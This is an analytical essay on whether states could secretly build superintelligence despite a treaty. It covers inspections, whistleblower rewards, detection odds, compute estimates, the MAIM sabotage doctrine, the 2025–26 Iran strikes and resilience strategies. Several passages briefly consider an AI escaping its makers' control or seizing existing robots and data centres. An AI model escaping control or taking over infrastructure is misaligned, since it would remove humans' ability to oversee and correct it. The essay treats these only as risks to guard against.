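Under Scher's proposal, inspectors would interview researchers and officials about their work since the ban. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Separate interviews can expose contradictions, such as two engineers giving different accounts of the same machine. To prevent abuse, Scher suggests that the researcher's home country might oversee the interview. In a dictatorship, however, an engineer may not want to say much with a government official in the room.

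Scher also proposes using lie detectors, at least as a reason to investigate further. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. If a test wrongly flagged 5% of honest people, screening 10,000 honest researchers would produce 500 false suspects. Better technology might make the tests reliable enough, and he wants states to fund research into it.

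Search warrants could produce firmer evidence, because researchers need to record their ideas and results and so tend to leave files behind. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve a search. As a model for fast searches, he cites the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, in which a member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in any other member state, and the inspected state has no right to refuse.

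No state has ever used this power. An accuser may fear embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, or a demand to inspect its own sites in return. It may also have to reveal some of what it knows to tell inspectors where to look. The power could still have deterred some cheating, since a government can't know in advance that nobody will use it. But states might hesitate for the same reasons under an AI treaty that relied on a similar power. Routine visits to randomly chosen sites would avoid some of the embarrassment, because a visit would not imply an accusation.

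Investigators could use sting operations to test people's willingness to cheat. An investigator might pose as a recruiter for a secret project to see which researchers accept, or as a customer to see who will sell unregistered chips. Police use similar methods against drug dealers and terrorists. A sting can catch a willing participant before a project starts, but it gives little evidence about whether a real project exists. Foreign agents running stings inside China or the United States could also cause a diplomatic crisis.

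### Whistleblowers

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects. An insider can explain what a building is for and who ordered it, as Soviet defectors did for biological weapons. A single engineer could also report a project too small for satellites to detect, such as one using eight chips.

He models the rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the sanctions it collects in a case, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous, and the law protects them from retaliation. They are paid only if the case succeeds, so they have less to gain from inventing one.

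A government running a secret programme, however, won't willingly pay a fine that whistleblowers could share, so treaty members would need to set up a reward fund beforehand. Money also matters less to someone whose parents could go to prison. Scher therefore suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, along with secure and anonymous ways to report. None of these measures helps an engineer who can't leave a guarded site or doesn't know about the offer.

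He also proposes that leaders announce that secret AI work is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. A similar public order could encourage people to report a boss who was running a project without the leader's approval. It would help very little if the leader had started the project.

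Baker and colleagues caution that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. If each insider independently had a 0.1% chance of speaking out in a given year, a project with 1,000 staff would have a 63% chance of exposure within a year. A project with 50 staff would have only about a 5% chance, rising to 22% over five years. Real chances would not be independent, because a frightening test result might prompt many people to speak out at once, while a war might make almost everyone loyal.

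### How much certainty is enough?

Other states don't need a method that always finds a hidden programme. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows a model from cryptography in which a cheater wants above all to stay hidden. Such a cheater may give up if the chance of detection, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught, is high enough.

Several imperfect methods can add up to a good chance of detection. If four methods each have a 30% chance of finding a project and work independently, at least one succeeds 76% of the time. If they all fail in the same circumstances, the chance stays at 30%. Real methods probably fall between these two cases, since strict security would make a project harder for both spies and whistleblowers to expose but would not reduce the electricity a large cluster needs.

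Greater certainty also requires more intrusive monitoring. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A's monitoring would make it technically trivial for governments to read almost everything people do with AI. Only systems with a combined capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents would give consumers a firm guarantee that nobody stores their conversations. In reply, one of Plan A's creators wrote that the plan would still work reasonably well if this private share were much larger. Astral Codex Ten describes the rules for the chips themselves as quite ordinary and compares them to American controls on addictive medicines, which require manufacturers and pharmacies to register with the government and accept inspections.

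## How far could a hidden programme get before it was found?

A hidden programme succeeds only if it finishes before somebody finds and stops it. If the chance of exposure is *h* every year, a programme that needs *T* years has a (1 − *h*)ᵀ chance of staying hidden until it finishes.

| Yearly chance of exposure | Still hidden after 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 49% |
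| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 23% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 30% | 70% | 17% | 3% | 1% |

Finishing sooner helps a hidden programme about as much as hiding better does. If the chance of being found is 20% a year, cutting the work from ten years to five triples the chance of finishing undetected, from 11% to 33%. Keeping the ten-year schedule but halving the yearly risk to 10% would raise it to 35%. In practice the risk would vary. It is probably high while the state is diverting chips and building the site, lower while the machines run, and high again once the system does something that frightens the staff.

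### The Plan A model

The AI Futures Project tried to estimate both numbers in a supplement to *AI 2040* on covert projects, and its forecasters outlined the model in replies to readers. In one branch of the scenario, China signs Plan A but cheats by running a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research, so the covert project has about 0.5% as much compute as everyone else uses for research.

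One reader calculated from the branch that the covert project would reach "TED-AI" (top-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts) in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. The deal takes full effect in early 2030, and an unrestrained race would have produced superintelligence in 2031, so the reader was baffled that the last year of work would take more than ten. The forecasters did not dispute the dates. They replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has very little of it.

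In another exchange they estimated that the hidden project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. Taking 14 years to do one year's work is a 14-fold slowdown, which is smaller than the 30-fold gap in compute. That is plausible if extra chips bring diminishing returns and the project picks up some ideas from outside.

The forecasters think such a project has around a 10% chance of reaching TED-AI undetected before 2040. They are more worried about the deal itself, which they give about a 50% chance of dissolving or badly degrading by then.

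The yearly chance of exposure implied by the 10% depends on how likely the project is to finish in time. If ten years were certain to be enough, the chance would be about 20% a year. On the reader's dates, however, the project would usually still be unfinished in 2040, so some of the failures come from slowness and the yearly chance of exposure must be lower. If the project had an even chance of finishing in time, for example, it would be about 15%. The forecasters expect detection to improve over time, partly through lie detectors that don't yet exist. Even without lie detectors, they think other states would very likely find a project of this size, but they are less sure.

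Half a million chips is also a fairly modest assumption, at a third of the forecasters' median estimate for what a secret project could obtain. Astral Codex Ten reports that a project with 1.5% of the world's compute, the share Plan A might fail to locate, would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion. That share is six times the one in the branch, and the extra compute ought to shorten the work considerably, so both timelines are best read as rough guesses.

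Smuggling offers a partial check on the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Smugglers have therefore probably already moved a stock as large as the one in the branch. But these chips presumably went to many buyers, and evading American export rules is easier than hiding a single cluster from treaty inspectors. Indictments and press investigations have also turned up evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled chips, almost half the median estimate.

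### What 500,000 chips can do

The project's small share of world compute hides how much it could do in absolute terms. The following is simple arithmetic, separate from the Plan A model. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If the project gets 40% of that speed in practice, 500,000 of them perform

500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ operations a year.

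In September 2025 the largest published estimate of the computation used to train any model was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which the hidden cluster could do in a month. An earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes a leading company building data centres for a training run of 10²⁸ operations, which would take the hidden cluster about 19 months.

A hidden project could match the 2025 frontier every month and still need 14 years to match the 2030 frontier. Repeating old training runs doesn't lead to superintelligence, so the monthly figure can overstate the threat. The project also needs chips for the experiments researchers use to decide what to train, and for running any AI systems that help with the research.

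Its hardware would wear out too. A participant in the *AI 2040* discussion believes that most AI chips break after about five years of use. Suppose half fail every five years and the project can't replace them. After ten years it would have 125,000 chips left, and would have done only as much computing as the full set could do in a little over five years. Real failure rates depend on how hard the operators run the chips, but a project cut off from new supplies would fall further and further behind a world that was still building chips.

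### Better algorithms

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, the compute needed falls tenfold in a little over two years, though the range allows for anything from 17 months to nearly four years.

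That pace came from a whole industry, and a small group working alone would be slower. The AI Futures Project imagined a hidden project with 100,000 chips in a world that has shut down AI development. In its scenario, the project improves its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 between 2030 and 2040. That is a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 per year, compared with about 2.8 per year in Epoch AI's central estimate.

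Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to train superintelligence. The table shows how long the 500,000-chip cluster would need for training runs of different sizes, if every chip worked on the run without interruption.

| Operations needed with today's algorithms | Time with today's algorithms | With 10 times better algorithms | With 100 times better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 19 months | 2 months | 6 days |
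| 10²⁹ | 16 years | 19 months | 2 months |
| 10³⁰ | 160 years | 16 years | 19 months |

Uncertainty about algorithms matters more than a few hundred thousand chips more or fewer. If the task needs 10²⁹ operations, a tenfold improvement in algorithms would turn a project that outsiders would probably catch into one they could easily miss.

The averages may overstate how much a small project could gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much worse the models became. These experiments, together with estimates from other research, accounted for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from innovations whose benefit grows with scale, mainly the switch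 from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer used in today's language models. Progress for small models had therefore been far slower than the 22,000-fold estimate suggests.

Scale-dependence limits a laboratory with one server far more than a project with a cluster of 500,000 chips, which is large enough to benefit from most of what the industry had learned by 2025. The project would mainly miss improvements that appear only in runs too large for its cluster.

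### Leaked research and stolen models

A hidden project also doesn't have to discover everything itself. Plan A requires companies to publish their AI research, so a cheat would get any new method too. The forecasters accept this and try to limit the damage by having legal projects improve mainly through more compute, which a cheat can't copy from a paper. They also say that a huge library of practice tasks for AI, or software tuned to particular chips, is much harder to pass on than new architectures or training algorithms, which spread easily.

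A hidden programme could save more time through theft than by reading papers. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) distinguishes protecting model weights from protecting algorithmic secrets. A thief who gets only the algorithmic secrets can improve on the original model but still has to pay for training.

In Plan A, legally developed AI reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s. On the reader's dates, the covert project would take until 2043 to reach that level on its own, and then only about one more year to reach superintelligence. If it instead stole the weights of a legally developed expert-level model in 2036, it would have about an 80% chance of staying hidden for the remaining year, assuming a 20% yearly chance of exposure. That last step could take longer with so few chips, but the theft would still save many years.

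Plan A relies heavily on preventing such a theft. Astral Codex Ten says the data centres would have connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. A cheat might instead use the legal models through their normal service, but the forecasters expect monitoring of those services to make secret AI research very hard. All these safeguards would have to hold for years against a government that could also recruit insiders.

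### AI researchers and a late start

A project that used AI to do its research might not have to stay hidden for long. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that automated research could produce extremely powerful systems within a few months, and that companies might then want to do this research in secret. If the chance of exposure were 20% a year, a six-month project would have an 89% chance of staying hidden. The post also lists reasons secrecy might fail, including leaks by employees, foreign spies, the energy the computers would need, and the possibility that training powerful models requires contact with many customers.

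Automating research doesn't remove a hidden project's compute handicap. AI systems that do research also need chips, so a project with fewer chips than a leading laboratory would have fewer of these systems. It would also have to divide its chips between running them and testing their ideas.

The date when restrictions begin could matter more than anything the cheat does afterwards. Suppose the project works at a fourteenth of the speed of an unrestrained race, as the reader's dates imply, and has a 20% chance of being exposed each year. If restrictions begin when an unrestrained race would be one year from superintelligence, the project needs 14 years and has a 4% chance of staying hidden throughout. If they begin three months away, it needs three and a half years and has a 46% chance. If they begin one month away, it needs 14 months and has a 77% chance.

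These figures are only illustrative, but the forecasters also conclude that covert projects are much more worrying if a deal starts once AI has automated coding, or later. Their scenario starts about a year before that point, and they would prefer to start even earlier. But they also expect governments to become more willing to act as the effects of AI become more obvious, which would make an early deal politically harder to reach.

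### A method that needs far less compute

All these estimates assume that progress will continue to depend on large amounts of compute. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a new approach to AI to come from people experimenting with small models. He thinks that once it exists, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train superintelligence from scratch. If he is right, a government would need far fewer than 500,000 chips.

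People usually cite the human brain as evidence that such a method is possible. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion assumes that a brain needs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what an H100 provides. If so, the hidden cluster has the computing power of half a million brains. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and a programme with enough hardware to imitate a brain couldn't use it that way without knowing how brains learn.

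Another participant answers that sudden improvements that work with far less than frontier compute have been rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. That is a fair reason not to expect such an improvement in any particular year, but a weaker reason not to expect one within a decade. The same participant would worry more if much more effort were going into the search. Plan A would make expert-level AI abundant worldwide, so that effort could rise sharply if even a small part of it escaped monitoring.

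### From a hidden AI to visible power

A state might not be able to gain power from a hidden AI without building things that other states could see. A critic of Plan A in the AI Futures Project's discussion expects a cheat to use its AI to design robots, which would build better robots, more chips and eventually armies of drones. Other states would notice the mines, factories and power stations and could bomb them. The critic puts the chance that they would already have discovered the project through espionage at over 70%. A 70% chance over ten years is equivalent to about 11% a year.

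How much industry the cheat must build depends on what the rest of the world already has. In Plan A, robots and data centres are everywhere, so a secretly built AI could try to take control of existing machines. The critic would prefer to dismantle the chip industry, which would leave a hidden AI with little to take over. One of the forecasters replies that this might make a small project more valuable. A project with 100,000 chips gains little while everyone else has powerful AI, but could gain much more if everyone else has stopped.

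Some uses of superintelligence need little new industry. A government could use it to break into foreign networks or plan a coup, and neither would show up on a satellite photograph. The critic also makes an exception for a system capable enough to build invincible machines in a basement, though nobody knows whether that is possible.

The system's makers might lose control of it while it was still in the laboratory, years before the state had built a factory. Other states would see from a visible industrial build-up that a rival was about to gain military power, but that warning might come too late if nobody controlled the AI.

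## Would threats of sabotage or attack deter it?

A government that fears a rival's project can threaten to wreck it before it is complete. If the rival believes the threat, it may decide the project isn't worth starting. Such threats work best against large, visible projects, and they give a government that wants to build anyway another reason to keep its project secret.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

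Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if a rival were about to build superintelligence, a state would expect its survival to be in danger whether the rival lost control of it or kept control, because a rival in control could dominate the state. Sabotage would therefore look better than waiting.

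Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal against its critics. They worry most about fully automated AI research, because it could let a country only months ahead leap to superintelligence. They say a promise to use the system peacefully would not reassure other countries, and give the example of American assurances to Russia.

A worried state would start with espionage. It could then covertly interfere with the rival's training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say leaders may consider bombing if the milder steps fail. Those steps also serve as warnings to the builder that other states know about the project and are willing to go further.

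Hendrycks and Khoja think today's leading projects are vulnerable to all of this. The projects depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

MAIM is named after Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack because the victim could still destroy the attacker. Under MAIM, the sabotage comes before any attack by the builder, so it is closer to denial than to revenge. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the builder need not know who sabotaged the project, because the risk of losing it is a deterrent by itself.

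Frightened governments could act rashly, so the proposal includes measures to keep deterrence stable. Rivals would discuss what would trigger sabotage and how their responses would escalate. They would build data centres away from cities, to limit civilian deaths, and learn to tell a dangerous project from one that runs consumer services. They would also avoid fortifying their projects in ways that suggest they are preparing to seek dominance. Inspections could later replace some spying.

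No government appears to have adopted MAIM as its policy, but it is also partly a prediction about what states will do anyway. In the forum discussion *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, one reader complains that the original paper presents what its authors want as inevitable. The prediction could be right even if the policy were bad, so a leader planning a secret programme would have to take it into account.

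### When losing the project costs little

Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues object that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as having it sabotaged, since it ends up without the project either way. This matters for the illustrative leader who values winning at 100 and mutual restraint at 60. If a finished project has a 20% chance of killing everyone and the rival holds back, building is worth 80 to that leader, which is 20 more than restraint.

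Now suppose other states have a chance *s* of stopping the project. If they do, the leader is back at 60, minus a cost *c* for wasted money, damage and lost standing. Building pays when

20(1 − *s*) > *cs*

If *c* is zero, the leader can expect to gain from building even when sabotage is 99% likely, because a failed attempt does the leader no harm. If *c* is 5, the leader holds back once *s* is above 0.8, and if *c* is 20, once it is above 0.5. To deter the leader, the threat therefore needs to make failure harmful as well as likely.

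A secret programme lowers *s*, because other states must find the project before they can stop it. Suppose they can stop 80% of the projects they know about but have a 50% chance of finding a hidden one in time. Then *s* is 0.8 for an open project and 0.4 for a secret one. If *c*, the loss from getting caught, is 20, the threat deters the open project but not the secret one. To deter both, *c* would have to be above 30.

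The consequences of getting caught might well be that severe. The forum post *outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* predicts that nuclear states would treat a secret build-up as extremely escalatory and respond with threats, sabotage or pre-emptive attacks. A leader who expects this has more to lose by hiding a project than by running it openly, but only if discovery is likely enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Rehman and his colleagues that threats can help even if they don't stop a state from building superintelligence. If rivals reserve their harshest sabotage for the most dangerous methods, such as fully automated research, the state has a reason to choose safer ones. It must also divert money from research to defences. If it ignores repeated warnings, other governments learn how determined it is.

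Most of these benefits depend on the builder receiving warnings, and nobody can warn a builder whose project they haven't found. Fear of attack could still slow a secret programme by keeping it small. A builder that might otherwise have used millions of chips may settle for a cluster it can hide, and then need years longer to finish.

### Finding the right target

Other states also need to know how far a project has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that they often won't. Chips, compute and data centres are the easiest to watch, but progress can also come from better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American policymakers and AI developers in January 2025 because it cost much less than its American competitors. At least a dozen American laboratories work on leading models, often at several sites, and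 Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate. A state might also spread false information to seem further behind than it is.

These problems can lead to two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, take this for a race to superintelligence and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until China had won. Fear of the second mistake makes the first more likely. That fear could also lead each government to think the other was about to attack and that it should strike first.

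More intensive spying wouldn't necessarily help, because a spy with enough access to measure a programme's progress can often steal its methods too. A government that caught the spy could not tell whether he was there to measure progress or to steal.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They expect talks and inspections to reduce the dangers. They are right that governments can panic without such a doctrine. But inspections mainly help with sites that a state has declared, and the sites of a secret programme would be undeclared.

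Secrecy strengthens this objection to MAIM more than any other. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, notes that AGI lacks the radiological signatures of nuclear weapons. In the earlier example of a satellite search, a state that attacked every site its analysts had flagged would hit about fifty innocent targets.

### What counts as crossing the line?

A threat can deter a state only if that state knows what it must not do. Mazarr, one of Rehman's co-authors at RAND, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that anyone could specify this. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, so no single step would be the obvious moment to attack.

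David Abecassis, another critic, has nearly the opposite worry. He thinks fully automated research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, so a rival that waited for such research to begin would act too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. If those projections are wrong, states could draw the line earlier to leave a wider margin of safety.

Hendrycks and Khoja also think deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja do accept that some lines, such as "AGI", are too vague to be useful.

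The comparison with the power grid is flawed because everyone would notice a national blackout within seconds, but a laboratory can automate its research without anything changing outside the building. Automation is also arriving gradually. The builder of a secret system might know that it had crossed the line months before anyone else did.

Concealment might be a better red line for secret programmes. States could warn that they would treat any large undeclared cluster as hostile, whatever it was used for. Spies would then need to prove only that the cluster existed. The line would be fair only if states had first agreed to declare their clusters, so such a threat works better alongside an agreement than in place of one.

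### Harder and more scattered targets

Rehman, Mazarr and their colleague Karl Mueller doubt that either superpower could carry out the threat. Mazarr explains that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a serious obstacle to halting a whole national industry. It matters less for a secret programme, which might have only one or two large sites, though the attacker would have difficulty finding them.

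A builder could protect the programme from attack by spreading it across several sites. Suppose it uses ten sites, and an attacker has an independent 80% chance of finding and disabling each one. The attacker would disable all ten only 11% of the time, and on average two would survive. But training one large model across distant sites is much harder, so spreading out would slow the programme.

Finished models are even easier to protect. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An attack that destroyed every chip would stop further training, but a copy in a safe elsewhere would survive, and so would the staff's knowledge. The builder could start again wherever it found enough chips.

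Hendrycks and Khoja argue that fortifying a project is expensive, and that a state that hardens its data centres while refusing inspections and ignoring warnings gives others good evidence of what it intends. This argument applies to defences that satellites can photograph, such as concrete walls and missile defences. But a state can also protect a project by concealing it, and if the concealment works, rivals won't have this evidence.

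### The June 2025 strikes on Iran

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development, which makes the strikes of June 2025 a useful test. One target was a uranium enrichment plant that Iran had started building in secret inside a mountain at Fordow. American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009, only days after Iran had told the IAEA about it. Iran then finished the plant, and by 2025 it was enriching uranium there to 60%, close to weapons grade.

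Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. Seven American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan, where Iran processed uranium. Iran responded, with advance notice, by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire began on 24 June.

President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites, but American agencies disagreed about how long they had set back Iran's nuclear programme. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a few months in a leaked preliminary assessment. The CIA's director said Iran would need years to rebuild several important facilities, and in early July a Pentagon spokesman estimated a delay of one to two years.

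The bombs heavily damaged the buildings, but the IAEA could not verify where all of Iran's enriched uranium was, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July. Before the war, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. By March 2026 the United States and Iran were fighting again.

The strikes show that a state may carry out a threat of this kind and that the victim may choose a limited response. They are weaker evidence that such threats deter. Years of warnings, sanctions and sabotage had not persuaded Iran to give up enrichment, although they may have discouraged it from building a bomb. The strikes also left inspectors knowing less than before, which could make a later secret programme harder to detect. Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is also seen as counterproductive, because Iraq's hidden enrichment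 programme grew in the years that followed.

A delay of a year or two could matter more against an AI programme than against a nuclear one. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can build a more stable system with inspections. A country that had lost its chips and couldn't buy more might need that long to recover. But model weights would be even harder to trace than Iran's uranium, because a spy could copy them and an official could carry them out in a pocket.

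The biggest difference is that China and Russia have nuclear weapons and Iran did not, so an attack on Chinese or Russian territory could lead to nuclear war. The June 2025 strikes are therefore weak evidence of whether the United States would bomb a Chinese data centre, or whether China would believe a threat to do so.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon said drones had hit two of its facilities in the Emirates and a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain. The attacks cut power, and water used to put out the fires did further damage. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes the weapons as missiles and reports that the attack knocked some American warfighting capabilities offline.

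These attacks support the claim that data centres are easy to damage. Iran reached these very expensive buildings with conventional weapons while at war with a much stronger opponent. The attacks also gave governments an example of a state treating a private company's computers as military targets.

However, Iran's strikes did not test deterrence. Iran was attacking an enemy and its partners during a war, and there is no sign that it was trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Nor did it threaten an attack that Amazon could have avoided by changing how it developed AI.

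Amazon could advise its customers to move their work to data centres in other regions. A secret programme would find that harder, because to rent a large replacement cluster it would have to involve a cloud company and explain what the chips were for. If other states could find the programme, a single successful attack might therefore set it back further than it would set back an open company.

### Would the threat start the war it should prevent?

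RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash have developed a framework for judging when the race for advanced AI could lead to a preventive attack. They argue that leaders face the most pressure to attack when they expect the rival's lead to be decisive and lasting, think an attack would delay the rival for a long time, and consider the likely consequences bearable compared with the alternatives.

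As a rough illustration, suppose a leader thinks a rival's project has a 30% chance of giving the rival dominance, and that an attack has a 50% chance of preventing this. Attacking would cut the risk of dominance by 15 percentage points. If it also carried a 5% risk of nuclear war, it would make sense only if the leader considered nuclear war less than three times as bad as the rival's dominance.

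If the leader is only half sure that the project exists, the benefit falls to 7.5 points while the risk of war stays about the same. Nuclear war then needs to be only 1.5 times as bad as domination for the leader to hold back. Uncertainty can therefore protect a secret programme, but it can also make an attack more likely if the leader assumes that a project hidden so carefully must be close to success.

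In the RAND exercise in which players advised the US government on AGI, how seriously they considered responses that could upset the nuclear balance depended heavily on how large an advantage they thought the first country to build AGI would gain. People who tell governments that AGI will bring permanent dominance may therefore be making an attack more likely.

A CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considers what a country that is behind could do. It divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. Stokes discusses sabotage by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The United States could also steal or copy the technology, although he warns that its intelligence agencies have not been organised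 for that kind of theft for decades. His last and most dangerous option is to destroy China's data centres with missiles and bombs, possibly before China has AGI.

News coverage made the report sound more aggressive than it was. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the report's statement that a country that was behind *could* attempt sabotage. TechRadar reported that Stokes said the United States *should* do so. CNAS actually recommended an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. Stokes later said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

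Even planning for such attacks has effects abroad. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warns that people from the think tank could carry these ideas into government. Chinese officials who believe this have a reason to hide and protect data centres, even those unrelated to superintelligence.

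CNAS's options also give China no clear way to avoid attack. A state could comply with a threat against fully automated research and still build other kinds of AI. But to comply with a threat against developing AGI, China would have to give up a goal that the United States is openly pursuing, and it would have little reason to do that unless the United States accepted a similar limit.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expect that under MAIM each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that states would be at least as dangerous if they had no agreed steps between doing nothing and going to war. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

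Talks about what would trigger sabotage could prevent some misunderstandings, and governments will prepare cyberattacks against each other anyway. But supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) also want governments to accept sabotage as normal, and officials who accept it may need less evidence before ordering it.

### Quiet sabotage of a secret project

Attacking a secret programme may be less likely to start a war than attacking an acknowledged one. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert. The IAEA later concluded that it was very likely an undeclared nuclear reactor. Syria denied building a reactor, and Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018. Because Syria would not say what it had lost, it had less need to retaliate to save face.

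A government with an undeclared AI cluster could be in the same position. If its training run failed for no clear reason, complaining publicly would reveal the project. It might prefer to blame an accident, and the saboteurs would have no reason to contradict that account. But Syria was much weaker than Israel, and a superpower that lost the same kind of project might be more willing to retaliate.

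Secret sabotage does little to deter governments other than the victim, since they won't give up their own projects over an attack they never heard about. They will learn more from a public attack, but publicity makes it harder for the victim not to respond.

Warning the builder in private is risky too, because the accuser has to reveal enough to show that it has really found the project, and the builder can use those details to find the leak or move the chips. If the accuser withholds its evidence, the builder may think it is bluffing. An open project doesn't create this problem, because the accuser can point to evidence that is already public.

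### Riding out a rival's lead

Two strategies from RAND researchers rely on reducing what a state could gain by reaching AGI first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to be able to survive the transition to AGI whatever course it takes. The country would make its AI industry more resilient to attack and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy, inspired by the changes that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, does not aim to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

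Mazarr's proposal is similar, but he adds a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. He also wants better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, including stronger cybersecurity, protection for power and water systems, and practice keeping the country running when some systems fail. An attacker should expect the victim to survive and retaliate, as after a nuclear first strike.

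In the illustrative example, suppose these preparations convince a leader that superintelligence would bring a useful lead but not domination, so that winning is worth 70 instead of 100. With a 20% chance that the project kills everyone, building is now worth 56, while restraint is still worth 60. The leader therefore holds back, even if nobody could have found the project. This means resilience can deter hidden programmes, against which threats of sabotage lose much of their force.

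How well resilience works depends on how powerful superintelligence would be. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, partly because new discoveries have to be tested and new weapons manufactured. If that is right, other countries would have time to adapt. If automated research instead produced a sudden leap, defences designed for an earlier kind of attack might fail. Resilience also does little about loss of control, because the threat of retaliation might not deter a system that had escaped its makers, and accidents can happen without anyone intending harm.

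Protecting AI systems from attack could also make secret superintelligence programmes harder to detect. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI system so that nobody can destroy it in a first strike. If Chinese analysts saw the United States concealing data centres, they could not easily tell whether it was protecting ordinary AI or building superintelligence. American analysts would face the same problem if China also hid its data centres.

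## Could an agreement make cheating unattractive?

An agreement can discourage cheating by punishing it, by giving members benefits they would lose by cheating, and by reassuring each state that the others are holding back. Threats of sabotage provide only the punishment.

Rewards can make restraint more attractive, as the leader from the earlier examples shows. This leader values winning at 100 and mutual restraint at 60, and thinks a finished project has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Finishing a secret project is therefore worth 80 on average. Suppose other states have a 40% chance of exposing and stopping it, which would leave the leader with 40. Cheating is then worth 64 on average, more than restraint, so the leader cheats. If members of the agreement also shared benefits worth 5, restraint would be worth 65 and the leader would hold back. The benefits would have to be worth more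 than 10 if the leader could cheat without being caught and still keep them.

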